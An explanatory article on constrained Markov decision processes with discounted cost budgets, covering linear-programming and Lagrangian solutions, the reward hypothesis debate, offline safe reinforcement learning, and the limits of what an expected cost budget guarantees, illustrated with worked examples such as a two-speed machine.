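# Constrained Markov decision processes with expected discounted cost budgets, and why learning from offline data makes safety harder

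## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker tries to earn as much reward as possible over time while keeping one or more costs within fixed limits. The model comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as factories and networks. It is now also the usual way to state problems in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns from experience how to act when some actions do harm. In the offline version, the program has only a record of what somebody else did and cannot try anything out before it is deployed.

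### States, actions and policies

At each step, the decision-maker observes a state $s$, which describes the current situation, and picks an action $a$. For a ship in a busy strait, the state might include the position, speed and heading of the ship and the vessels around it, and the action might be a change of speed or heading. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is called the Markov property. The state must therefore contain all the information that affects what happens next. In this example it must include the ship's speed, because two ships at the same spot can move to different places if their speeds differ. The initial-state distribution $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state.

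A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. For example, a ship's policy in open water might be to hold course always, or to hold course with probability 0.9 and slow down otherwise. Randomised policies like the second are important when there is a limit to respect. A policy could also depend on the whole history of the process, but one that depends only on the current state is enough for the problem here.

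Each action yields two numbers, a reward and a cost. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures what the designer wants more of, such as distance covered or goods delivered, and the cost $c(s,a)$ measures what the designer wants to limit, such as fuel burnt, minutes spent in a restricted zone, or collisions. If the cost is 1 whenever an accident happens and 0 otherwise, the sum of the costs is the number of accidents.

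The process may run indefinitely, so a plain sum of rewards or costs could grow without limit. Discounting prevents this by multiplying a reward or cost that arrives $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number the designer picks that is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later, and about 0.35 ten steps later. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a reward or cost of 1 at every step totals 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

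### The problem

Even with the policy settled, no two runs need be alike. The starting state varies, the policy may randomise, and the same action can lead to different states. The model therefore scores a policy by averages over all the runs that it could produce, each weighted by its probability. The expected discounted reward and the expected discounted cost are

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

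$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over runs under policy $\pi$. The designer also sets a budget $d$, the threshold that the expected discounted cost must not exceed. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

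A policy is feasible if its true expected discounted cost is at most the budget $d$. Feasible policies are compared only by reward, so a policy gains nothing by keeping its cost further below $d$. A policy that exceeds the budget even slightly is ruled out, however high its reward.

The problem has no solution if every policy has an expected discounted cost above the budget $d$. If $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a single step, no policy's discounted cost can exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a budget of that size excludes no policies. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses this value as the upper end of its budget range.

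Whether a policy is feasible also depends on the initial state distribution $\mu_0$. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, in which $\gamma = 0$, so only the first step counts. A run scores −1 if it starts on the left and moves right, 0 if it starts on the left and stays there, and 1 if it starts on the right. The constraint is that the average score must be at least zero. If at most half of the runs start on the left, every policy satisfies the constraint, because the runs that start on the right offset any negative scores. If all runs start on the left, only the policy that never moves right satisfies it.

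Many applications have more than one thing to limit. With $K$ costs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and a budget for each, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_k}(\pi) \le d_k \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A policy must satisfy all the constraints at once, so staying well under one cost budget does not make up for exceeding another. For example, *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses a simulated racing car that must drive fast while meeting two constraints, one on smooth driving and one on keeping to the lane.

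Papers differ in their notation and sometimes in how they define the problem, so a threshold of 10 does not mean the same thing in every paper. Many write the budget as $\kappa$ or $\tau$. Le and colleagues state the main objective as a cost to minimise, while the blog post equivalently treats every cost as a negative reward with a lower bound. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, multiply the discounted sums by $1-\gamma$, which turns them into weighted averages per step. On that scale, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a budget of 0.5 becomes 0.05. Other papers change the problem itself. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds up rewards and costs over runs of a fixed length, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets its threshold on the expected cumulative cost without a discount factor.

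### Where the model comes from

Operations researchers were working on sequential decisions with side constraints by the 1960s. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that decision problems with a fixed or random end date can be written as linear programs, which maximise a linear quantity under linear constraints. They did this because linear programming handles large numbers of side constraints well, unlike dynamic programming, the standard method. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) studies the discounted problem in the form used here, with one discounted reward to maximise and inequality constraints on others, and also allows infinitely many states.

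The standard text is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite for the definition. Altman had communication networks in mind. The book's publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, including short delays, few losses and high throughput. These objectives conflict, much as speed and safety do on a road.

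### Why state the limit apart from the reward?

If a designer subtracts a fine from the reward for each collision instead of imposing a constraint, the best policy may still be unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training starts, so if the pay per trip is high enough, the best policy may be to drive recklessly.

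Suppose, for example, that reckless driving lets the car fit in one more trip an hour, worth 20 dollars, but causes one extra collision every hundred hours. Recklessness then earns an extra 2,000 dollars per collision, so it remains profitable if the fine per collision is any lower than that. If fares double, the fine must exceed 4,000 dollars. To choose the right fine, the designer must know how much extra reward the car can earn per collision, which is rarely known before the car has learned to drive.

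In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. A collision rate is usually easier to defend than a fine, because a regulator, an insurer or a member of the public can have an opinion on how many collisions are too many without knowing anything about the fares.

Not everyone accepts that constraints are necessary. Read narrowly, the reward hypothesis put forward by the computer scientist Richard Sutton implies that a single reward function is enough for any problem one might want an intelligent agent to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that CMDPs contradict this reading. The same post grants that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, such as when a government wants to slow a virus while keeping the economy productive. Ease of specification is a more modest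 argument for constraints than necessity, and probably a stronger one. Whether a well-chosen penalty could always replace a constraint is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how one solves the problem.

### The offline setting

OpenAI's procedure of moving the fine until the car behaves takes for granted that somebody can watch the car drive. This is the online setting: the program acts, observes the rewards and costs that follow, and revises its policy. In the offline setting it cannot. It receives a fixed log

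$$D = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, c_i, s'_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

in which each of the $N$ records holds a state, the action that somebody took there, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. Nobody can add to the log. The program knows the discount factor and the budget, and it must work out everything else, the transition probabilities included, from these records. It then hands over a policy. No one runs that policy before deployment, not even briefly, and no one collects new data to settle a doubt about it. Its first day of work is also its first test.

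The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. It might be a crowd of human drivers, an old controller or several generations of software, and the rules they followed are usually unavailable to the learning program. Le and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study constrained "batch" (offline) learning, assume that some policy meets the constraints but allow that the policies behind the data may all have violated them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) likewise starts from a log that contains both safe and unsafe runs. Copying the log therefore doesn't guarantee staying within the budget, since the policies that produced it may have had a different budget or none.

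Le and colleagues note that a designer can define a new safety cost after the data has been recorded, provided that the recorded states and actions are enough to compute it. For example, a haulage firm that decides this year to limit harsh braking can compute a braking cost for every step in last year's records, if they include speed from moment to moment.

Such a restriction is easiest to justify where experiments could kill someone. Brahmanage and Kumar give the example of the Singapore Strait, a narrow and crowded waterway where ships must keep to lanes, avoid restricted zones and stay clear of one another. No one would let a program learn by trial and error there. But ships broadcast their position, speed and heading through the automatic identification system, which leaves a large record of how vessels have actually moved. Brahmanage and Kumar also observe that a fast and accurate simulator,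 which might replace real experiments, is often too expensive to build for a complex environment.

Learning from offline data does not change the constraint. $J_c(\pi)$ is still the cost that the policy would incur in the real strait, under the real transition probabilities. If that cost exceeds $d$, the policy is infeasible, even if an estimate from the log falls below $d$. Some formulations, such as the one in the 2026 paper on behaviour regularisation, also require the learned policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. This requirement addresses the difficulty of learning from a log and is not part of the CMDP.

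### A machine with two speeds

For example, a machine might have one state and two actions, fast and slow. At each step, fast gives a reward of 2 and has a probability of 0.1 of causing a cost of 1, which represents a breakage. Slow gives a reward of 1 and never causes a cost. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$ and the budget is $d = 0.5$.

With a single state, the transition probabilities don't affect the calculation. The discount weights add up to 10, so a machine that always runs fast earns $2 \times 10 = 20$ and has an expected discounted cost of $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$, twice the budget. A machine that always runs slow earns 10 and uses none of the budget, so it is feasible.

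The log has 200 steps. The behaviour policy ran the machine fast in 20 of them and slow in the other 180.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost of 1 at each step | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected discounted reward, if always chosen | 20 | 10 |
| Expected discounted cost, if always chosen | 1.0 | 0 |
| Steps in the log | 20 | 180 |

An engineer who built the machine and knows its breakage rate can use every row of this table. Someone in the offline setting does not know the figure of 0.1 and has only the 200 records, each with the cost of 0 or 1 incurred at that step. They have just 20 observations from which to estimate the cost of running the machine fast.

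## How is the best policy found when the dynamics are known?

When the designer knows the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, linear programming can find the best policy. Derman and Klein applied this method to decision problems with side constraints in the 1960s. The program calculates how often each action should occur in each state, and these frequencies determine the policy.

### Occupancy measures

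Solving for the policy directly is awkward because a policy's expected cost is not a linear function of its action probabilities. Suppose a ship enters a restricted zone only if it holds course at two successive points, and it holds course with probability $p$ at each. It enters the zone with probability $p^2$, so lowering $p$ from 1 to 1/2 lowers the probability of entry from 1 to 1/4. Over many steps, the expected cost involves higher powers and products of these probabilities, which makes it hard to search for the best policy.

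The difficulty disappears if one describes a policy by what it does over time. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, leave this factor out, so their shares add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

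The expected discounted reward adds up, over all steps, the reward of each state-action pair times the chance of being there at that step. Grouping the terms by pair instead of by step gives

$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \nu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \nu_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure $\nu_\pi$, so averaging two occupancy measures also averages their rewards and costs.

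### The linear program

Not every set of shares is achievable. A ship cannot spend half its time in a harbour that it never enters. The shares must satisfy a flow equation in every state:

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a').$$

The left side is the total share of time spent in state $s$. The right side adds up the two ways of being there, which are starting in $s$ and arriving from some state $s'$ one step earlier. The whole problem is now

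$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d.$$

The unknowns are the shares, one per state-action pair, and everything in the problem is linear in them. There is one flow equation per state and one inequality per budget, and standard software solves such programs efficiently. To read a policy off the solution, divide each action's share by the total share of its state:

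$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')}.$$

In a state with a total share of zero, any choice will do, because the policy never gets there.

For the machine with two speeds, the flow equation only requires the shares of fast and slow to add up to 1. If $q$ is the share of fast, the expected discounted reward is $10 \times (2q + (1-q)) = 10 + 10q$ and the expected discounted cost is $10 \times 0.1q = q$. Reward rises with $q$, so the best policy uses the largest $q$ the budget allows, which is 0.5. It picks fast or slow with equal probability at each step, and has an expected discounted reward of 15 and an expected discounted cost of 0.5, the full budget.

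### Why the policy needs no memory

The program returns a policy that depends only on the current state. A policy that also uses the history, for example by slowing down after a run of breakages, cannot do better. Csaba Szepesvári gives a short proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

The occupancy measure of any policy, even one that uses the whole history, satisfies the flow equations, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The division formula above gives a memoryless policy from this measure. Substituting that policy's action probabilities into the flow equations leaves only the total shares of the states unknown, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The state shares of both the original policy and the memoryless one solve these equations, so the two policies' shares are equal. The policies therefore have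 the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected reward and cost.

For example, suppose the machine alternates between slow and fast, starting with slow. The discounted share of fast is $0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots)$, or about 0.474. A memoryless policy that runs fast with probability 0.474 at every step earns the same 14.74 and has the same expected cost of 0.474.

### What a budget changes

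An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has a reward but no budget, always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one action in each state with certainty. That policy is best wherever the process starts. With a budget, the best policy may have to choose between actions at random, and which policy is best may depend on where the process starts.

The best policy may have to randomise, as the machine example shows. The machine has only two deterministic memoryless policies. Always running fast exceeds the budget, and always running slow earns 10, which is 5 less than the even mixture. Szepesvári shows that in other problems the loss from ruling out randomisation can be as large as the entire gap between the best policy and the worst.

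However, the policy needs little randomising. The linear program has a best solution in which the number of non-zero shares is at most the number of states plus the number of budgets, a fact that Chen and colleagues use to reduce the data their method needs. Every state the policy visits uses at least one of those shares, so few are left to give any state a second action. Altman's textbook shows that with $K$ budgets, some best policy randomises in at most $K$ states. For example, a ship with a single fuel budget and a million possible states needs to randomise in at most one of them.

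The best policy may also depend on the initial-state distribution. In Szepesvári's one-step example with a left and a right state, moving right scores −1, staying left 0 and starting on the right 1, and the average score must be at least zero. The reward to maximise is 1 for every run that ends up on the right and 0 for the others, so without the constraint it would always be best to move right. Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. The reward is $1 - \beta p$, and the constraint is

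$$-\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta) \ge 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

Reward falls as $p$ rises, so for $\beta$ above 0.5 the best policy stays left with probability exactly $(2\beta-1)/\beta$. That is 1/3 when 60% of runs start on the left, 2/3 when 75% do, and 1 when they all do. The best action on the left depends on the share of runs that start on the right, even though those runs never pass through the left state. This also undermines Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state it has reached. Ordinary dynamic programming relies on this principle.

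Some designers will not accept a policy that randomises its actions. Szepesvári points out that randomised decisions are hard to explain and to hold anyone accountable for, whether on a website or in a self-driving car. But requiring a deterministic policy can make even the feasibility question, whether any such policy satisfies the constraints, NP-hard. No known method answers an NP-hard question quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

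The proof, from a paper by Eugene Feinberg, turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a CMDP. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network of one-way roads that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is a standard hard problem. In the CMDP, the towns are states and the roads out of each town are its actions. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so a traveller who follows it ends up going round some loop. The traveller receives a reward of 1 on every departure from the home town, and $\gamma = 1/2$. If the traveller returns home every $m$ steps, the discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. With four towns, the total is 16/15 for a complete tour, 8/7 for a three-town loop, 4/3 for a two-town loop, and 1 if the traveller never returns home. Two constraints, requiring the total to be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15, can therefore be met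 by a deterministic policy only if the network has a complete tour. A fast way to check whether such a policy exists would also be a fast way to decide whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

Randomised policies avoid this because they can reach 16/15 as a weighted average, for instance of 8/7 and 1, even in a network that has no tour. Linear programming can be used to check whether any randomised policy is feasible.

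The feasibility question is hard because there are two constraints. With a single budget, solving an ordinary MDP gives the policy with the lowest expected cost, and that policy can always be deterministic. Finding the *best* deterministic policy is still hard with one budget, because one can turn either of the puzzle's two constraints into the objective.

### Turning the budget into a price

Linear programs become unwieldy when the number of states is very large, and most learning algorithms take another route. They charge a price for cost and solve an ordinary MDP. For a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost, known as the Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian is

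$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda \geq 0$ to minimise $L$ for a given policy. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can drive $L$ to minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ without limit. If the policy is within budget, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$. Choosing the policy that maximises $L$ against this opponent therefore solves the original constrained problem.

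If the opponent moves first and fixes $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the best reply is the policy that maximises the single reward $r - \lambda c$, which any method for ordinary MDPs can find. The value of that reply, $D(\lambda)$, is never lower than the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy's expected discounted cost is at most $d$ and its net penalty is therefore never positive. Because the problem is linear in the occupancy measure, the lowest value of $D(\lambda)$ equals the best feasible reward, so the order of moves does not change the value.

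For the machine, always fast gives $L = 20 - 0.5\lambda$ and always slow gives $L = 10 + 0.5\lambda$. The larger of the two is lowest at $\lambda = 10$, where both equal 15, and this is the reward of the best policy. The value $\lambda = 10$ is also the rate at which a slightly larger budget raises that reward, so permitting 0.1 more cost would earn the machine's owner 1 more reward.

How high can the price go? The usual way to bound it is the Slater condition, which assumes that some policy $\pi_0$ stays strictly below the budget. The slack is the largest margin by which a policy can do so. Since $D(\lambda)$ is at least $L(\pi_0,\lambda)$, the best price $\lambda^*$ satisfies

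$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_0)}{d - J_c(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy. For the machine, always slow has a slack of 0.5, and the bound is $(15-10)/0.5 = 10$, which happens to be exact. As the slack shrinks, the bound grows. With a budget of 0 there is no slack at all, and every price from 10 upwards solves the problem equally well.

### Why the right price is not enough

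Even when $\lambda^*$ is known, maximising $r - \lambda^* c$ can give a policy that exceeds the budget. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that this maximisation is enough. At $\lambda = 10$, fast earns $2 - 10 \times 0.1 = 1$ per step after the penalty, the same as slow. Every mixture is then equally good, including always fast, which has twice the allowed cost. Always fast is best at any smaller $\lambda$ and always slow at any larger one, so no $\lambda$ makes the even mixture the only optimum.

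This happens whenever the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising. The version that replaces the constraint with a penalty is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic best policy. That policy ties with the right answer under the penalty but doesn't solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only a player who also plays at random can't be exploited.

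*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, using long-run averages instead of discounted sums. A patrolling robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal. Suppose instead that the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 per step at the base and a fixed reward per step in each region. If both region rewards are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If the higher region reward is above 1, the robot moves to that region and stays there. If both are exactly 1, every policy has the same average reward.

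### Alternating updates and averages

Algorithms get round the tie by adjusting the price repeatedly and averaging what the policy does. In round $k$, the algorithm finds a best policy $\pi_k$ for the current price and then updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises after a round that is over budget and falls after one that is under. Here the algorithm can compute $J_c(\pi_k)$ exactly; in the offline setting it must estimate it from the log.

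Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 0 for the machine, with $\eta = 1$, and that ties go to slow. Always fast is best in the first 20 rounds and exceeds the budget by 0.5 in each, which raises $\lambda$ to 10. Always slow is best in the next round, which lowers $\lambda$ to 9.5, and the two policies alternate from then on. No single round produces the right policy, but the average over rounds approaches it. After 100 rounds, 60 have been fast, so the average cost is 0.6, and after 1,000 rounds it is 0.51. The average cost approaches the budget from above, so stopping early leaves a policy that is slightly infeasible. In this example, leaving the first 20 rounds out of the average removes the excess.

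The same calculation works in general. If the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, adding up its updates shows that the average overrun after $K$ rounds is at most $\lambda_K/(\eta K)$. This bound shrinks towards zero as long as the multiplier stays bounded, which is one reason so many proofs assume the Slater condition.

The average is taken over occupancy measures because cost is linear in them. One can average these measures and derive a policy from the result, as Chen and colleagues do, or keep all the policies, draw one at random at the start of a run and follow it throughout. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) uses such a mixed policy. Neither method is convenient for large neural networks. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, and storing every network is impractical.

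*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats the procedure as a game between one player who picks the policy and another who picks the penalty per unit of cost. A player's regret is how much worse it has done than the best single choice in hindsight. If both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, the averaged policy approaches the best one. With standard methods, the error remaining after $K$ rounds is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

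Szepesvári proposes a way to make the policy itself converge. In each round, the algorithm changes the current policy slightly instead of jumping to a new best one, and it adjusts the Lagrange multiplier much faster. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy converges to the required half-and-half mixture, though slowly and with oscillations. When he swaps the speeds, the policy swings between the two extremes. He observes that nearly all papers that use two speeds adjust the multiplier more slowly than the policy, as in the version that fails in his simulation, and says he has not seen a complete analysis of his own version.

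Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They train a policy that takes the current price as an extra input, and they keep updating the price after deployment. The price then records how far the robot has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that, under the Slater condition and some technical assumptions, the long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability 1. In a simulation where the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. This guarantee does not carry over directly to a discounted budget, which gives most weight to the first steps, when the price has had little time to adjust.

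### Can one reward replace the constraint?

Szepesvári concludes that Sutton's reward hypothesis, if it means that one reward is always enough, is too limiting for problems with constraints, because merging the rewards into one is not enough to solve them. He also offers a milder reading, that research should concentrate on problems with one objective. He thinks CMDPs support this reading because the alternating method solves a constrained problem with tools built for unconstrained ones.

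Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, grant that if the goal is to produce one particular deterministic policy, some reward will always do it. But they want the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. They argue that learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

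By that standard, they prove that a single reward can replace several only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. A constrained objective does not, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies. In the machine example, the policies get better as the share of fast rises from 0 to 0.5, but beyond 0.5 they become infeasible and rank below all the feasible ones. Under any single reward for fast and slow, the total is a linear function of that share, so it cannot rise up to 0.5 and then fall.

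Despite its title, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al.) proves that for some convex MDPs, a broad class that includes CMDPs, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as the original goal. The paper shows that a sequence of rewards is enough, with one reward per round and an average taken at the end. A defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly say that a CMDP needs only an algorithm built to maximise one reward at a time, but it does not follow that a designer can write down one reward in advance and leave the rest to the algorithm.

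A more philosophical defence is that a constrained objective is not a rational goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies five axioms that preferences must satisfy for a single reward to represent them. One is independence, which requires that if A is preferred to B, a coin toss between A and a third option C is preferred to a coin toss between B and C. The paper shows with a small example that CMDPs can violate this axiom, and the machine violates it too. Always slow is preferred to always fast, which is infeasible. Mixing each of them half and half with always slow reverses the preference, because the first mixture is still always slow and earns 10, while the second is the best policy and earns 15.

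Whether this reversal counts against constraints or against the axiom depends on where the budget comes from. If the machine's owner dislikes breakages, the reversal is odd, and it would make more sense to set a penalty for each breakage and subtract it from the reward. If a regulator has capped the average breakage rate, the reversal is expected, because the cap applies to the whole mixture and running slowly in one part of it allows faster running in another. Many safety limits are caps like the regulator's, and violating the axiom is a weak objection to them.

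Another way to make a single reward work is to enlarge the state, since Skalse and Abate's theorem applies only when the states stay the same. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises runs that exceed the limit. If the penalty is large enough, every best policy of the enlarged problem keeps its expected cost within the budget. Such a policy may not be the best one within the budget, because the penalty applies to individual runs and the budget only to their average. With an infinite penalty, no run may exceed the limit. The machine would then have to run slow for its first seven steps, since a single breakage in any of them costs at least $0.9^6$, or about 0.53. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty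 with a bounded one, which makes it possible to limit both the lost reward and the constraint violation during learning.

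## What does an expected discounted cost budget promise?

Suppose the designer knows that a policy's true expected discounted cost exactly meets the budget, with $J_c(\pi) = d = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy can still do serious harm in a single run, late in a run, from a particular starting state or after an unlikely event, because $J_c$ averages over all of these.

### Single runs

A policy meets this budget if its total discounted cost is 0 in 95% of runs and 10 in the other 5%. When a single step can cost at most 1, a total of 10 means that something breaks at every step, forever. This policy has the same expected cost as one that costs exactly 0.5 in every run.

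The budget limits how common bad runs can be. If costs are never negative and a policy meets a budget of $d$, then by Markov's inequality a run's discounted cost is $x$ or more with probability at most $d/x$. With a budget of 0.5, at most half of the runs can have a discounted cost of 1 or more, and at most 5% can have one of 10 or more.

Overruns are common even for the machine with two speeds. Under the best policy, the machine runs fast half the time, so it has a 5% chance of breaking at each step. A breakage in any of the first seven steps costs more than 0.5 by itself. The chance of at least one such breakage is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%, so at least that share of runs exceeds the budget even though the policy is feasible.

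*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy may satisfy its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method therefore calculates a limit for each step from the remaining budget and time, and checks every action against that limit.

### Late costs

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1 adds about 0.12 to the discounted total if it occurs at step 20, and about 0.005 if it occurs at step 50. A policy that incurs no cost in its first 29 steps and a cost of 1 at every step afterwards has a discounted cost of $10 \times 0.9^{29}$, or about 0.47. It is feasible under any budget at least that large, even though it never stops doing harm.

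Discounting has a natural meaning if the process might end at any time. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of ending after every step, so that it lasts 10 steps on average. The expected undiscounted total cost of a run then equals $J_c$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, because a cost at step $t$ only occurs if the run lasts that long. For a ship that will sail for years, the same discount factor gives almost no weight to most of the voyage.

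*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows how discounting can distort a plan meant to minimise cost. A traveller can reach a goal in five moves that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or circle forever at 1 per move. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and circling costs infinitely much. At a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and circling costs 10, so the best discounted plan never reaches the goal. At 0.95, reaching the goal costs less than circling. A discount factor closer to 1 therefore solves the problem in this example, but the designer has to know how close to 1 it must be.

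Small weights also make danger harder to detect. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that over long horizons, discounting shrinks the values a program uses to tell safe states from unsafe ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision certain to happen at step 50 adds only 0.005 to the expected cost, and a small error in a learned estimate can hide that difference.

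### Converting a limit on an episode

People usually state safety limits as plain totals, such as at most 20 dangerous actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many safe reinforcement learning tasks do so, and that the limit must be on the same scale as $J_c$. To convert a limit of $\kappa$ over $T$ steps, divide it into equal shares of $\kappa/T$ per step and multiply by the sum of the discount weights:

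$$d = \frac{\kappa}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\kappa = 20$, $T = 1000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a budget of about 2.0. A designer who used 20 as the discounted budget without converting it would allow a cost of 0.2 per step, or about 200 dangerous actions per episode.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) derive the formula in *Feasible Actor-Critic* for a cost that is 1 when an action is dangerous and 0 otherwise, explicitly assuming that costs are spread evenly over the episode. The assumption holds for the two-speed machine under a memoryless policy, because the chance of a breakage is the same at every step. It fails for a ship that starts in open water and later reaches a crowded strait.

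When costs are uneven, the conversion can be wrong in either direction. If all 20 dangerous actions come in the first 20 steps, the episode is within its limit, but its discounted cost is 18.2, about nine times the budget. If the agent takes no dangerous actions in the first 500 steps and one at every step after that, the episode has 500 dangerous actions, 25 times the limit, but its discounted cost is 0.65. A benchmark that scores undiscounted totals may therefore give a failing score to a policy that meets its discounted budget.

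### Averages over starting states

$J_c$ also averages over starting states. Suppose the process has a 90% chance of starting in a state with an expected discounted cost of 0.1, and a 10% chance of starting in one with an expected discounted cost of 4.1. The average is 0.5, so the policy is feasible under a budget of 0.5. Unlike bad luck during a run, this danger can be foreseen from the starting state.

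Ma and colleagues illustrate this with emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second, or 10 metres at 10 metres per second. It can avoid a collision only from starts that leave at least this distance. They trained a policy under a constraint on the average over starts, using only starts from which stopping was possible. They then tested the policy from a grid of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The starts from which the car stopped in time did not match those from which it could have stopped according to the formula.

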